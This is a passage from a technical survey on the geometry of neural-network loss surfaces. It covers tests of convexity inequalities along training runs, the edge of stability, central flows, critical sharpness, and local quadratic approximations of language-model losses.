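Random planes also miss large flat regions. In *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) look for convex sets of weights on which the network's outputs for a given data set are exactly or nearly constant. One way to build such a set is to change the weights entering a ReLU neuron without changing its input on any example for which it is on. The outputs then stay exactly the same until the neuron switches on for another example. In a ReLU network of width 64, the median distance the weights can move along such directions before the outputs change appreciably is about 300 times the distance along random ones.

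Their main test network has three hidden layers of 128 neurons, ten outputs and about 67,000 weights. Once it reaches high accuracy, small enough steps along 16% to 64% of the weight directions in the second and third layers, changing one layer at a time, leave its outputs unchanged. Counting equations would instead suggest that solutions are isolated, because the 10,000 MNIST images used for the analysis give 100,000 output values, more than the number of weights.

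The loss is constant on such a set, and therefore convex there. This does not give any point a convex neighbourhood, because the set has fewer dimensions than the weight space and so contains no ball. A straight, flat floor does not determine whether the loss is convex around it, as the loss $\frac12a^2b^2$ showed earlier.

### Basins around language models

Reports of basins in large language models also rely on random directions. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) find that, along most directions, a model performs almost equally well within a certain distance of its trained weights and loses all its abilities beyond it. Pre-training creates a wide basin for basic abilities, and fine-tuning creates narrower ones inside it for skills such as mathematics, coding and safety. But performance drops sharply along the worst direction, which they searched for separately.

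Bu and colleagues list these landscapes among the evidence that the loss of language models is convex-like, but the basins appear in benchmark scores. A flat floor in the score is weak evidence about the curvature of the loss, because the score counts each answer as right or wrong, while the likelihood that the model assigns to the text changes smoothly. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and always gives the likelier one. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.9 to 0.51, the score does not change, but the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 0.67.

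Along a line from the centre of the basin, the error rate rises at the walls and then stays high and roughly constant, which no convex function can do. The region of weights with good scores might still be convex, but that is a weaker property than convexity of the loss on that region.

A slice along a random direction also makes a basin look wider than it is along its steepest directions. In the million-weight example above, the average curvature is 0.0009 and the largest is 100, so a random step can be about 330 times as long as a step along the steepest direction for the same rise in a quadratic loss.

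## Convexity inequalities checked along training runs

Several groups have checked whether the inequalities used in convergence proofs hold at the points that training visits, rather than along a line through the loss surface chosen by a researcher. Satisfying these inequalities during training is a much weaker condition than convexity, but it can be enough to prove convergence.

### Why a proof needs only the path

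Take gradient descent and any fixed point $w^*$. Expanding the square gives the distance to $w^*$ after one step:

$$\lVert w_{t+1}-w^*\rVert^2=\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2-2\eta\,\langle\nabla L(w_t),w_t-w^*\rangle+\eta^2\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert^2$$

Suppose the star-convexity inequality towards $w^*$ holds at every point the run visits, so that the inner product is at least $L(w_t)-L(w^*)$, and suppose the gradient is never longer than $G$. Adding up $T$ steps cancels all the distances except the first and the last, which leaves

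$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(L(w_t)-L(w^*)\big)\ \le\ \frac{\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta G^2}{2}$$

With the best constant learning rate, the right-hand side is $\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert\,G/\sqrt T$, a standard rate from convex theory. As Bu and colleagues point out, the proof uses the loss only at the visited points and at $w^*$. The proof still works if the inequality fails by a constant factor. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, note that if the inner products add up to only $K$ times the total excess loss, with $0<K<1$, the bound gets worse by a factor of $1/K$.

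The toy loss $(ab-1)^2$ passes this test easily, although it is not convex near any of its minimisers. On the run described earlier, which starts at $(2,0)$ and converges to about $(2.02,0.495)$, the inner product at the first three points is 1.98, 1.98 and 2.00 times the excess loss, compared with exactly 2 for a convex quadratic.

### Does the gradient point towards the endpoint?

Kleinberg, Li and Yuan (2018), in *An Alternative View*, start from the noise in SGD. Let $v_t=w_t-\eta\nabla L(w_t)$ be the point that a step along the full gradient would reach. SGD lands at $v_t-\eta\omega_t$ instead, where $\omega_t$ is the gradient noise. On average, the sequence $v_t$ then follows gradient descent on a smoothed loss $\bar L(v)=\mathbb E\,L(v-\eta\omega)$, in which narrow dips disappear. Their assumption is one-point convexity of this smoothed loss, in the strong form:

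$$\langle\nabla\bar L(v),\,v-w^*\rangle\ \ge\ c\,\lVert v-w^*\rVert^2$$

If the inequality holds and the learning rate $\eta$ is small enough, then with probability at least one half SGD gets within a squared distance of order $\eta r^2/c$ of $w^*$ and stays about that close for a long time. Here $r$ bounds the noise. Getting closer takes a smaller learning rate.

They checked a simpler condition, that the inner product is positive, using the network after 300 epochs as the reference point. The models were a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet (in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones), with about a million weights each. Across five runs per setting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the full gradient at the start of each epoch satisfied this condition throughout training, except early on for DenseNet on CIFAR-10. A VGG network of similar size did not show this pattern.

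A test of the smoothing used 100 random points within a distance of 0.5 of one point per epoch, and the inner products were always positive. In a million dimensions this is an easy test, because a random displacement of length 0.5 moves the weights only about 0.0005 along any given direction. Points one SGD step away, which are more relevant to training, gave similar results.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path*, test the inequality with the loss values included. Let $\ell_k$ be the loss on the batch used at step $k$. A run is "epochwise star-convex" if in every epoch

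$$\sum_{k}\Big[\ell_k(w_k)-\ell_k(w^*)-\langle\nabla\ell_k(w_k),\,w_k-w^*\rangle\Big]\le0$$

If the inequality holds and the learning rate is below $1/\beta$, the distance to $w^*$ never grows from one epoch to the next. The experiments used a fully connected network and variants of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and Inception, trained with plain SGD and cross-entropy, with the final weights as $w^*$. On MNIST the inequality held in every epoch. On CIFAR-10 it failed for the first several epochs and held afterwards.

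A stricter version requires the inequality to hold at every step, which guarantees convergence to a global minimiser. Zhou and colleagues recorded every tenth epoch and found that most steps satisfied it, except in the early epochs on CIFAR-10 and the last several on MNIST, when the loss was already almost zero. Far fewer steps satisfied it in fully connected networks too narrow to reach zero loss.

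The theorem for the stricter version requires the inequality to hold towards *every* minimiser of the current example's loss, but the experiment checks it towards only one reference point. Even for the two-weight loss, the inequality can hold towards one minimiser and fail towards another. At $(1.1,1.1)$ it holds towards $(1,1)$, but the downhill direction leads away from $(2,\frac12)$. The theorem also assumes that the set of shared minimisers is bounded and not empty, but cross-entropy usually has no minimiser, and rescaling the neurons of a ReLU network makes the set unbounded. The epochwise result is better supported because it needs only one $w^*$, and it also held throughout a test with the squared loss on MNIST.

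The widest range of tasks comes from Guille-Escuret, Naganuma and colleagues (2023), in *No Wrong Turns*. They ran each training run twice, first to obtain the final weights $w_T$ and then to measure two quantities for the sampled gradient $g_t$ at every step:

$$\text{RSI}=\frac{\langle g_t,\,w_t-w_T\rangle}{\lVert w_t-w_T\rVert^2},\qquad \text{EB}=\frac{\lVert g_t\rVert}{\lVert w_t-w_T\rVert}$$

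The first quantity, RSI, comes from the restricted secant inequality, which requires it to stay above some $\mu>0$. The second, EB, comes from an "upper" error bound, which requires it to stay below some constant $\Lambda$. This bound limits the gradient from above, unlike the error bound equivalent to the PL condition. If both inequalities hold along the run, each step with a learning rate of $\mu/\Lambda^2$ multiplies the squared distance to $w_T$ by at most $1-\mu^2/\Lambda^2$, whichever batches SGD draws. The ratio RSI/EB is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction from $w_T$ to the current weights.

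| Task | Cosine during most of training | Steps with a negative cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0075 to 0.02 | None |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Above 0.0018 | A few, in the first epoch and near the end |
| Transformer, WikiText-2 | Above 0.05 | None |

The results for labelling pixels in aerial photographs were similar. Larger batches gave larger cosines, as expected, since averaging reduces noise. The adaptive optimiser Adam gave smaller cosines than SGD.

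A positive cosine this small guarantees only slow progress towards the endpoint. The best possible step multiplies the distance to the endpoint by $\sqrt{1-\cos^2}$, so halving that distance takes about 14,000 steps at a cosine of 0.01 and about 430,000 at 0.0018. The linear rate also requires a finite $\Lambda$. On ImageNet and WikiText-2 the networks did not fit every example, so the sampled gradients stayed large as the weights approached $w_T$, and EB grew sharply towards the end.

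### Choosing the endpoint afterwards

All three studies took a run's own later weights as $w^*$, which partly decides the result in advance. With plain SGD and a constant learning rate, $w_t-w_T$ is $\eta$ times the sum of all the gradients still to come, and $g_t$ is one of them. It therefore contributes $\eta\lVert g_t\rVert^2$ to its own inner product, which is always positive. Summing the distance identity over the whole run, with $w^*=w_T$, gives

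$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\langle g_t,\,w_t-w_T\rangle=\frac{\lVert w_0-w_T\rVert^2+\eta^2\sum_t\lVert g_t\rVert^2}{2\eta}$$

The right-hand side is positive for any loss, so SGD's steps always point towards the run's own endpoint on average, although individual steps may not. The star-convexity test of Zhou and colleagues is more informative because it also requires the inner products to exceed the drop in loss.

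Guille-Escuret and colleagues discuss this bias and illustrate it with a random walk in many dimensions. When $T-t$ steps remain, the cosine between the next step and the direction to the walk's endpoint is about $1/\sqrt{T-t}$, even though the walk has no preferred direction. By this formula, the cosines measured on CIFAR-10 match those of a random walk with 2,500 to 18,000 steps left, and the ImageNet value of 0.0018 matches that of one with about 309,000 steps left, or roughly 60 epochs of 5,000 batches. The size of these cosines is therefore weak evidence by itself. Their near-constancy for most of training is better evidence, since a random walk's cosine rises steadily. The transformer's 0.05 is also harder to attribute to chance, because a random walk reaches that value only in its last 400 steps.

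Guille-Escuret and colleagues also built two simple functions, one of them convex, on which the cosine is often negative, so the test can fail. The cosine can be negative even on a convex function because a single batch's gradient need not point away from the minimiser of the average loss. For example, the average of $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$ has its minimum at 0, but at $w=0.5$ a gradient step on the first term alone moves $w$ towards 1. A negative cosine on one batch therefore does not prove non-convexity either.

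The bias remains if the new reference point comes from the same run. Zhou and colleagues repeated their test with the weights after 60, 80, 100 and 120 epochs as reference points, but each set of weights still contains every step the run had taken up to then.

Kleinberg and colleagues, who call this a "chicken-and-egg concern", found a better control. They trained networks with about 10,000 weights on CIFAR-10 for ten epochs, then continued each in 50 separate runs of 140 epochs with different random seeds. The distance between endpoints was at least 40. They then took inner products between the gradients along all the runs and the directions to all the endpoints. For the ResNet, 2 of 343,000 inner products were not positive, and for the DenseNet, 0.1% were not. The total equals 50 runs times 140 epochs times 49 endpoints, which suggests that they left out each run's own endpoint.

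If the runs had moved independently after the split, about half of these inner products would have been negative. The gradients therefore share a direction that no run's own history can explain. It is less clear whether this holds for larger networks or independent runs, because the networks were tiny and all the runs shared their first ten epochs. Copies that separate after a shared start often end in one connected low-loss region, as the averaging experiments showed, but independent runs usually do not.

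### Curvature along the step

A different choice of reference point avoids the endpoint altogether. Tran and colleagues define the instantaneous convexity gap between the current weights and a point $u$ as

$$\text{gap}_t(u)=\ell_t(w_t)-\ell_t(u)-\langle\nabla\ell_t(w_t),\,w_t-u\rangle$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on the current batch. For a convex loss it is never positive. If $u$ is the previous point on the path, a Taylor expansion turns the gap into $-\frac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the last step and $H$ the Hessian of $\ell_t$. The gap is therefore negative when the loss curves upwards along the step just taken.

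Bu and Xu (2024), in *Gradient descent with generalized Newton's method*, use almost the same quantity to set the learning rate automatically. At some steps, their method evaluates the batch loss at the current weights and one step forwards and backwards along the update direction $p$, and fits

$$L(w-\eta p)\approx L(w)-b\eta+\tfrac12A\eta^2$$

The best learning rate is then $b/A$. The method uses this rate only if the curvature $A$ and the slope $b$ are positive and the fit has an $R^2$ above 0.99. With three points, the fit always passes the $R^2$ check, because a parabola can fit any three points exactly. Bu and Xu plot the fitted curves for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with SGD and for the language model GPT-2 trained with AdamW. Their optimiser did about as well as tuned learning-rate schedules on many tasks.

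Bu and colleagues later cite this work for the claim that convexity along gradient directions is "universally observed". The optimiser's success is weak evidence that such convexity is universal, because the method keeps the old learning rate whenever the curvature comes out negative, so it works even if this happens often.

Positive curvature along the gradient would also be unsurprising, because the gradient of the squared loss lies in the range of the Gauss-Newton matrix. At $(1.1,1.1)$, the loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$ has curvature 2.63 along its gradient and $-0.21$ in the perpendicular direction, so a test along the gradient cannot detect the negative curvature.

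### Testing the inequality instead of the assumption

Tran and colleagues measure the inequalities themselves because network losses are already known to be non-convex, so showing that convexity fails would add little. Most convergence proofs use convexity only to bound a few expressions, and those bounds might hold without it. If they do, a weaker assumption could replace convexity in the proof, but if they don't, no other assumption can repair the proof, because it relies on a false statement.

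For proofs based on convexity, they measured the convexity ratio:

$$\frac{\sum_t\langle\nabla L(w_t),\,w_t-w^*\rangle}{\sum_t\big(L(w_t)-L(w^*)\big)}$$

This is the $K$ of the weakened proof above, and for a convex loss it is at least 1. They took $w^*$ from the end of an earlier training run and computed $\nabla L$ on the full data set or on a batch of 100,000 examples. They trained each model with SGD with momentum and with AdamW:

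| Task | Average gap to the previous point | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Negative (convex) | Above 1 with AdamW, above 0.5 with SGD |
| BERT, a language model with 110 million weights | Changes sign | Between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | Negative (convex) | Negative |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | Positive (not convex) | Fails, much as for GPT-2 |

The standard proof could explain the training on CIFAR-10 and, with a bound ten times looser, the training of BERT. For GPT-2, the loss curves upwards along individual steps, but over the whole run the gradient steps tend to point away from $w^*$, so local convexity along the path doesn't guarantee the global inequality that the proof needs.

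The failure on ImageNet is hard to reconcile with the almost always positive cosines that Guille-Escuret and colleagues found. The networks' different depths may explain the discrepancy, but the bias towards the endpoint is also a plausible reason, since it fully affects sampled gradients and has much less effect on the large-batch gradients that Tran and colleagues used.

Proofs for non-convex losses usually assume smoothness instead. Tran and colleagues estimated smoothness by dividing the change in the batch gradient over one step by the length of the step. The estimates stayed bounded, but in many runs they were between $10^3$ and $10^6$, and they grew when the learning rate fell. A single smoothness constant $\beta$ for the whole run would therefore allow only tiny steps.

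Smoothness proofs work by showing that each step makes progress. Tran and colleagues tested this by taking the inner product of the last step with the gradient at the new point, computed on a fresh batch. The proofs predict a negative value, meaning that the loss is still falling in the direction of the step. The value was positive on average in almost every deep learning experiment. The only exception was GPT-2 trained on the Pile, where it also became positive when they shuffled the data or switched to another text collection.

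This failure is not evidence against convexity, because it can occur even on a one-dimensional quadratic. If the curvature is $h$, any learning rate above $1/h$ makes the step overshoot the minimum and the inner product positive, yet the loss still falls at every step as long as the learning rate is below $2/h$. Tran and colleagues similarly suggest that the optimiser bounces between the walls of a narrow ravine. The proofs do not apply here because they require steps short enough not to overshoot.

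They also tested an identity that needs neither convexity nor smoothness. If each step $\Delta$ is multiplied by a random number $s$ from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the expected change in the loss equals the expected value of $\langle\nabla L(w+s\Delta),\Delta\rangle$. When they trained GPT-2 this way, the running sum of these inner products stayed close to the running sum of the loss changes, as expected.

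### Off the path and before training

These measurements describe the loss surface only at the points visited during training. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their inequality cannot hold everywhere for all 50 endpoints, because on the line between two of them there are points where the downhill direction leads to only one of the two. Their runs almost never visited such points, but an optimiser taking a different route might.

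The path is also unknown until the run is over. A run with another learning rate visits other points, so the measured inequality does not apply to it. In a further experiment, Kleinberg and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at different epochs. The later they lowered it, the farther from the start the run ended and the lower its loss was. Every run satisfied one-point convexity towards its own endpoint, but the inequality could not have been used to predict which endpoint a run would reach or how good it would be.

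The bound at the start of this section also depends on the distance $\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert$ and the lowest loss, neither of which is known in advance. Guille-Escuret and colleagues compute the learning rate that would bring each step closest to the endpoint, RSI/EB², and find that it rises and then falls on ImageNet, much like the schedules practitioners use. They note that this rate cannot be used to tune a run in progress, because computing it requires the endpoint.

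Using the endpoint as $w^*$ also breaks a step in the usual proof for SGD. The proof replaces the sampled gradient with its average, which is valid only if $w^*$ is independent of the batches drawn later, and the endpoint depends on them. Inequalities on the sampled gradients need no averaging, so they avoid this problem, but they describe only one sequence of batches.

A guarantee made before training requires an inequality that holds across a whole region and a proof that the run stays in that region. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song prove both for extremely wide networks. For networks of ordinary size, Bu and colleagues say they do not know why convex-like behaviour appears or how many steps it takes to set in.

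## Replacing the loss by a local quadratic

Inequalities checked along a run describe only the points that the run visited. Several groups have tried a more demanding test. They freeze the loss surface at one point of training, replace it with a simple formula, continue training on the formula, and compare the result with the real run. The obvious formula is the second-order Taylor expansion around the current weights $w_0$, where $H$ is the Hessian:

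$$Q(w)=L(w_0)+\langle\nabla L(w_0),w-w_0\rangle+\tfrac12(w-w_0)^\top H\,(w-w_0)$$

If $H$ has no negative eigenvalue, $Q$ is convex, and convex theory describes gradient descent on it exactly. If $Q$ also matched the loss closely during part of training, the theory would apply to that part even if the loss itself were not convex there.

### Training at the limit of the quadratic

Gradient descent on $Q$ multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, so it diverges once the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured how real networks behave near this limit. They used full-batch gradient descent, which has no sampling noise because it computes the gradient on the whole training set.

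One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a tiny learning rate of $2/600$, the sharpness climbed almost throughout training, which they call progressive sharpening, but stayed under 600. With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, as they would on the quadratic. About 215 steps later the oscillation was large enough to make the loss spike.

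The oscillation would have kept growing on the quadratic, but in the network the loss soon began to fall again, unevenly, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit. Cohen and colleagues found this regime, called the edge of stability, in fully connected and convolutional networks, in a transformer trained on WikiText-2, and in standard networks trained on all of CIFAR-10.

The learning rate limits the sharpness. When the learning rate dropped from $2/200$ to $2/300$ in the middle of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising and stopped only near the new limit of 300.

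Staying below the limit is possible but very slow. In a VGG network with batch normalisation, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to about 2,228 along the path that gradient descent takes with infinitely small steps. A learning rate low enough to keep that peak below the limit would need at least 16,622 steps to reach 99% training accuracy, while a learning rate of 0.16 needed 329.

The one-step bound of convex theory requires a learning rate below 2 divided by the sharpness, so it does not cover ordinary full-batch training. The textbook learning rate of 1 divided by the current sharpness lowered the loss at every step but did worse than a constant learning rate based on the initial sharpness. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wider networks, which fits the tangent-kernel theory, where the curvature hardly changes during training.

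### Why the oscillation does not grow forever

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the recovery with the third-order term of the Taylor expansion. Let $S$ be the sharpness, $u$ the top eigenvector, and $w^*$ a reference point at which $S=2/\eta$. Write $x_t$ for the displacement from $w^*$ along $u$ after $t$ steps, and $y_t$ for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds the limit. The quadratic rule gives

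$$x_{t+1}\approx-(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t$$

so the oscillation grows when $y_t$ is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The third-order term adds $\frac12x_t^2\nabla S$ to the gradient. Because $x_t$ enters as a square, a displacement to either side pushes the weights towards lower sharpness:

$$y_{t+1}\approx y_t+\eta\Big(\alpha-\tfrac12\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2x_t^2\Big),\qquad \alpha=-\langle\nabla L,\nabla S\rangle$$

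Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, so the sharpness rises by $\eta\alpha$ per step while $x_t$ is small. Once the sharpness passes the limit, the oscillation grows exponentially, and when $x_t^2$ exceeds $2\alpha/\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2$, the sharpness starts to fall. After the sharpness drops below the limit, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle starts again. In continuous time, these are predator–prey equations, and a conserved quantity keeps both variables bounded.

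Damian and colleagues show that gradient descent at the edge of stability behaves approximately as if it were minimising the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. Their analysis assumes progressive sharpening ($\alpha > 0$) and does not explain it. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue is near $2/\eta$, whereas Cohen and colleagues found that the next few eigenvalues also rise and level off there.

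The two-weight loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$ shows the mechanism exactly. If $e=ab-1$ is the error, a step of gradient descent multiplies $a^2-b^2$ by $1-\eta^2e^2$. Very small steps hardly change $a^2-b^2$, but a persistent oscillation shrinks it. This lowers the sharpness at the nearby solution, which is $\sqrt{(a^2-b^2)^2+4}$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the stability limit $2/\eta$ is 4, and the solution nearest the starting point $(2,0.55)$ has a sharpness of about 4.2. The loss rises from 0.005 to 0.020 in the first eleven steps, then falls to zero. The run ends near $(1.86,0.54)$, where the sharpness is 3.76. It settles below the limit instead of staying near it because nothing in this loss keeps raising the sharpness.

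The same recovery can happen on a convex loss. The function $a^2/(2(1-b))$ is convex wherever $b<1$, and its sharpness on the line $a=0$ is $1/(1-b)$. When $a \neq 0$, a gradient step lowers $b$, which makes the surface flatter. From $a=0.1$, $b=0.5$ with a learning rate of 1.1, the sharpness starts above the stability limit of $2/1.1 \approx 1.82$, the oscillation in $a$ grows for two steps, and the run then converges to a point with sharpness 1.5. The edge of stability therefore contradicts the assumption that one fixed quadratic describes many steps, but it is not evidence against convexity.

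### Averaging out the oscillation

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, model the average path and ignore the individual swings. Averaged over an oscillation, $x$ is zero but $x^2$ is not, so the average gradient is $\nabla L+\frac12\sigma^2\nabla S$, where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. Its value must be just large enough to stop the sharpness from rising. With one oscillating direction, this means $\sigma^2=2\alpha/\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2$, and the averaged path follows

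$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\Big(\nabla L-\frac{\langle\nabla L,\nabla S\rangle}{\lVert\nabla S\rVert^2}\nabla S\Big)$$

This is gradient descent without the part of the gradient that would change the sharpness. They call such an equation a central flow.

The loss along the central flow falls steadily. The measured loss is higher by about $\sigma^2/\eta$ because the weights oscillate up the valley walls, and it fluctuates because the size of the oscillation varies. The derivation is informal, but numerical solutions of the flow closely match long training runs of several architectures. A similar analysis covers RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. So far the theory applies only to full-batch training, while language models train on small random batches.

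### Critical sharpness

Measuring the sharpness of a large language model requires many Hessian products, which much of the fast code for training such models does not support. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) instead use the critical sharpness, $2/\eta_c$, which takes less computation. Here $\eta_c$ is the smallest learning rate at which the optimiser's next update would raise the loss. They search for it by doubling or halving the learning rate until they have bracketed $\eta_c$ and then bisecting, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

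If the loss is quadratic along the update and the update is the gradient $g$, the critical sharpness equals

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i^2\lambda_i}{\sum_i c_i^2},\qquad c_i=\langle g,u_i\rangle$$

where $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian. This weighted average never exceeds the true sharpness, and it can be much lower if the gradient has little to do with the steepest direction. In small networks trained with full batches, the critical sharpness stayed nearly constant early on, then jumped to the limit, while the true sharpness rose gradually. Like other measurements along the gradient, it is also a poor detector of non-convexity.

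For Adam, the relevant matrix is the preconditioned Hessian, which is the Hessian after rescaling each weight by the same running estimate of gradient size that Adam uses to scale its steps. Kalra and colleagues derive the limit for its largest eigenvalue as

$$\Big(\frac2\eta-\gamma\Big)\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the weight decay and $\beta_1$ the momentum setting. With the usual $\beta_1=0.9$ this is about $38/\eta$. In transformers trained with weight decay, the largest preconditioned eigenvalue climbed to this limit, stayed there while the learning rate was constant, and rose again when the learning rate fell.

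They also measured critical sharpness at the public checkpoints of OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights. The sharpness dropped quickly at first, then rose through the rest of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and a later, shorter stage. The learning rate was falling during this period, so the limit was rising too. This is good evidence of progressive sharpening at that scale, but it does not show that the run was at the limit.

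Kalra and colleagues also search for the learning rate at which a fine-tuning update would start to raise a different loss, such as the pre-training loss. When they trained OLMo-2 on mixtures of mathematics and general text, a mixture with about 70% general text allowed the largest step that raised none of their test losses. In actual training runs, about 60% gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge.

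### Two convex stand-ins for a language model

In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested how long a local approximation can replace the real loss. They trained a transformer with 150 million weights, not counting its embedding layers, on 3 billion tokens of web text. They used batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, and tuned the learning rate for each batch size. After every tenth of the run they saved the weights, then trained for the next tenth on a simplified loss fixed around those weights.

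One simplification makes the network's outputs linear in the weights but keeps the cross-entropy loss. This is the tangent-kernel approximation, made at the current weights instead of the random starting ones, and it turns training into logistic regression. A stronger simplification also expands this linearised loss to second order, which gives a quadratic whose curvature is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Both are convex because they leave out the part of the Hessian that contains all the negative curvature.

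Everything else stayed the same, including Adam's internal state and the learning-rate schedule. They then evaluated the resulting weights on the real network. The table shows how long, as a percentage of the training budget, the loss decrease stayed within 10% of the decrease in the real run. The maximum is 10 because the test lasted for 10% of the training budget.

| Batch size | Stand-in | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 90% |
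|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linearised network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linearised network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.4 |
| 1,024 | Linearised network | 0.3 | 2.3 | 7.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,024 | Quadratic | 0.3 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

Early in training, the approximations fail almost immediately. Near the end, they last for most or all of the test, which is about 290,000 steps at batch size 1, 4,600 at 64 and 290 at 1,024. The linearised network usually does better than the quadratic. One likely reason is that the curvature of cross-entropy falls as predictions become more confident, and a fixed quadratic can't reproduce that change.

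The quadratic's success late in training is partly due to the learning rate schedule. The learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, falling to 63% of the peak at the halfway point and about 13% at the 90% mark. Smaller steps keep the weights closer to the frozen point, where any Taylor expansion is more accurate. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights instead, the quadratic fitted very poorly. They suspect the edge of stability is responsible.

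A convex approximation can work well where the loss is not convex. At $(1.1,1.1)$ the two-weight loss has a Hessian eigenvalue of $-0.21$. Linearising the output there and moving to the nearest minimiser of the resulting quadratic gives $(1.0045,1.0045)$, which reduces the actual loss by 99.8%. Late in these runs, the neglected negative curvature likewise had little effect on how far the loss fell, though the experiment cannot show that negative curvature was absent.

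### The edge of convexity

Cai and colleagues took checkpoints from language models with 43, 104, 344 and 787 million weights, expanded the loss with its full Hessian, including the negative curvature, and simulated the optimiser on that quadratic. The simulation diverged at every learning rate, while the real training stayed stable. They call this situation the edge of convexity when the most negative eigenvalue is small compared with the largest positive one.

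Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-|\lambda|$, the displacement grows over $t$ steps by the factor

$$(1+\eta|\lambda|)^t$$

For $\eta|\lambda|=0.001$ this factor is about 1.6 after 500 steps and about 22,000 after 10,000 steps. A quadratic with slight negative curvature can therefore fit well over a short window but be useless over a long one. Lowering the learning rate only postpones the divergence. At half the learning rate, the factor is about 148 after 10,000 steps and reaches about 22,000 after 20,000.

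The growth in the language models was probably much faster. In one set of runs with the smallest model, Cai and colleagues measured a most negative eigenvalue of about $-850$, roughly 9% of the largest eigenvalue in size. If the largest eigenvalue was near Adam's limit of $38/\eta$, then $\eta|\lambda|$ was about 3.4. With momentum, the growth factor per step is the larger root $z$ of

$$z^2-\big(1+\beta_1+(1-\beta_1)\,\eta|\lambda|\big)z+\beta_1=0$$

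which is about 1.7 for these values. After 25 steps, the displacement would have grown by a factor of roughly 750,000. This agrees with their simulations, which ran for only 25 to 50 steps and still exploded.

The real run evidently stops following that model within a few dozen steps. Meterez and colleagues matched the loss for thousands of steps by dropping the negative curvature, so over such windows the real loss behaves more like a convexified version of its expansion than like the expansion itself. In a small network, Alain and colleagues found that the directions of negative curvature kept changing and that the surface soon departed from the quadratic. Neither of the two newer papers determines which of these effects matters more in language models.

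Cai and colleagues report that the ratio of negative to largest positive curvature is no more than about 0.1 after the warm-up (the initial phase in which the learning rate rises), but this ratio depends on the learning rate. In a sweep over the three larger models, 79 of 90 checkpoints from runs with the three lowest peak learning rates met their criterion for the edge of convexity. At the highest learning rates, some ratios exceeded 0.7. In the runs with the eigenvalue of $-850$, the ratio fell from about 0.09 to 0.03 or less as the learning rate decayed.

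### When the edge of stability disappears

Negative curvature makes the quadratic diverge at any learning rate, so Cai and colleagues had to cancel it before they could test for the edge of stability. They added a quadratic penalty just strong enough to raise the lowest eigenvalue to about zero, then simulated training at learning rates around the one used in training. At one checkpoint, the simulations showed a sharp stability limit only with the penalty. At many checkpoints, the smallest learning rate at which the simulation diverged was within 10% of the actual one.

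They found three circumstances in which training was not at this edge:

- After a large cut in the learning rate. When it fell to 30% of its previous value, no tested learning rate made the simulation explode at 35 of the 41 later checkpoints. After milder cuts from a high learning rate, the edge often returned.
- With small batches. For the 43-million-weight model on web text, training was close to the limit at batch sizes of 512 and 1,024 sequences. At 256, no tested learning rate exploded after step 3,600.
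- With a learning rate that was far too high. At the highest peak they tried, the stability limit was about a tenth of the learning rate in use. Training continued, but the final loss was worse.

Batch noise matters because the curvature differs between batches. Suppose there is one weight, and the curvature on a batch of size $B$ has mean $h$ and variance $s^2/B$. A step multiplies the mean squared displacement by $(1-\eta h)^2+\eta^2s^2/B$, which is below 1 when

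$$\eta<\frac{2h}{h^2+s^2/B}$$

For large batches, the limit on the learning rate is the familiar $2/h$. For small batches, it is about $2hB/s^2$, so stability depends on the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. In that case, the sharpness alone is not enough to tell whether training is at the stability limit.

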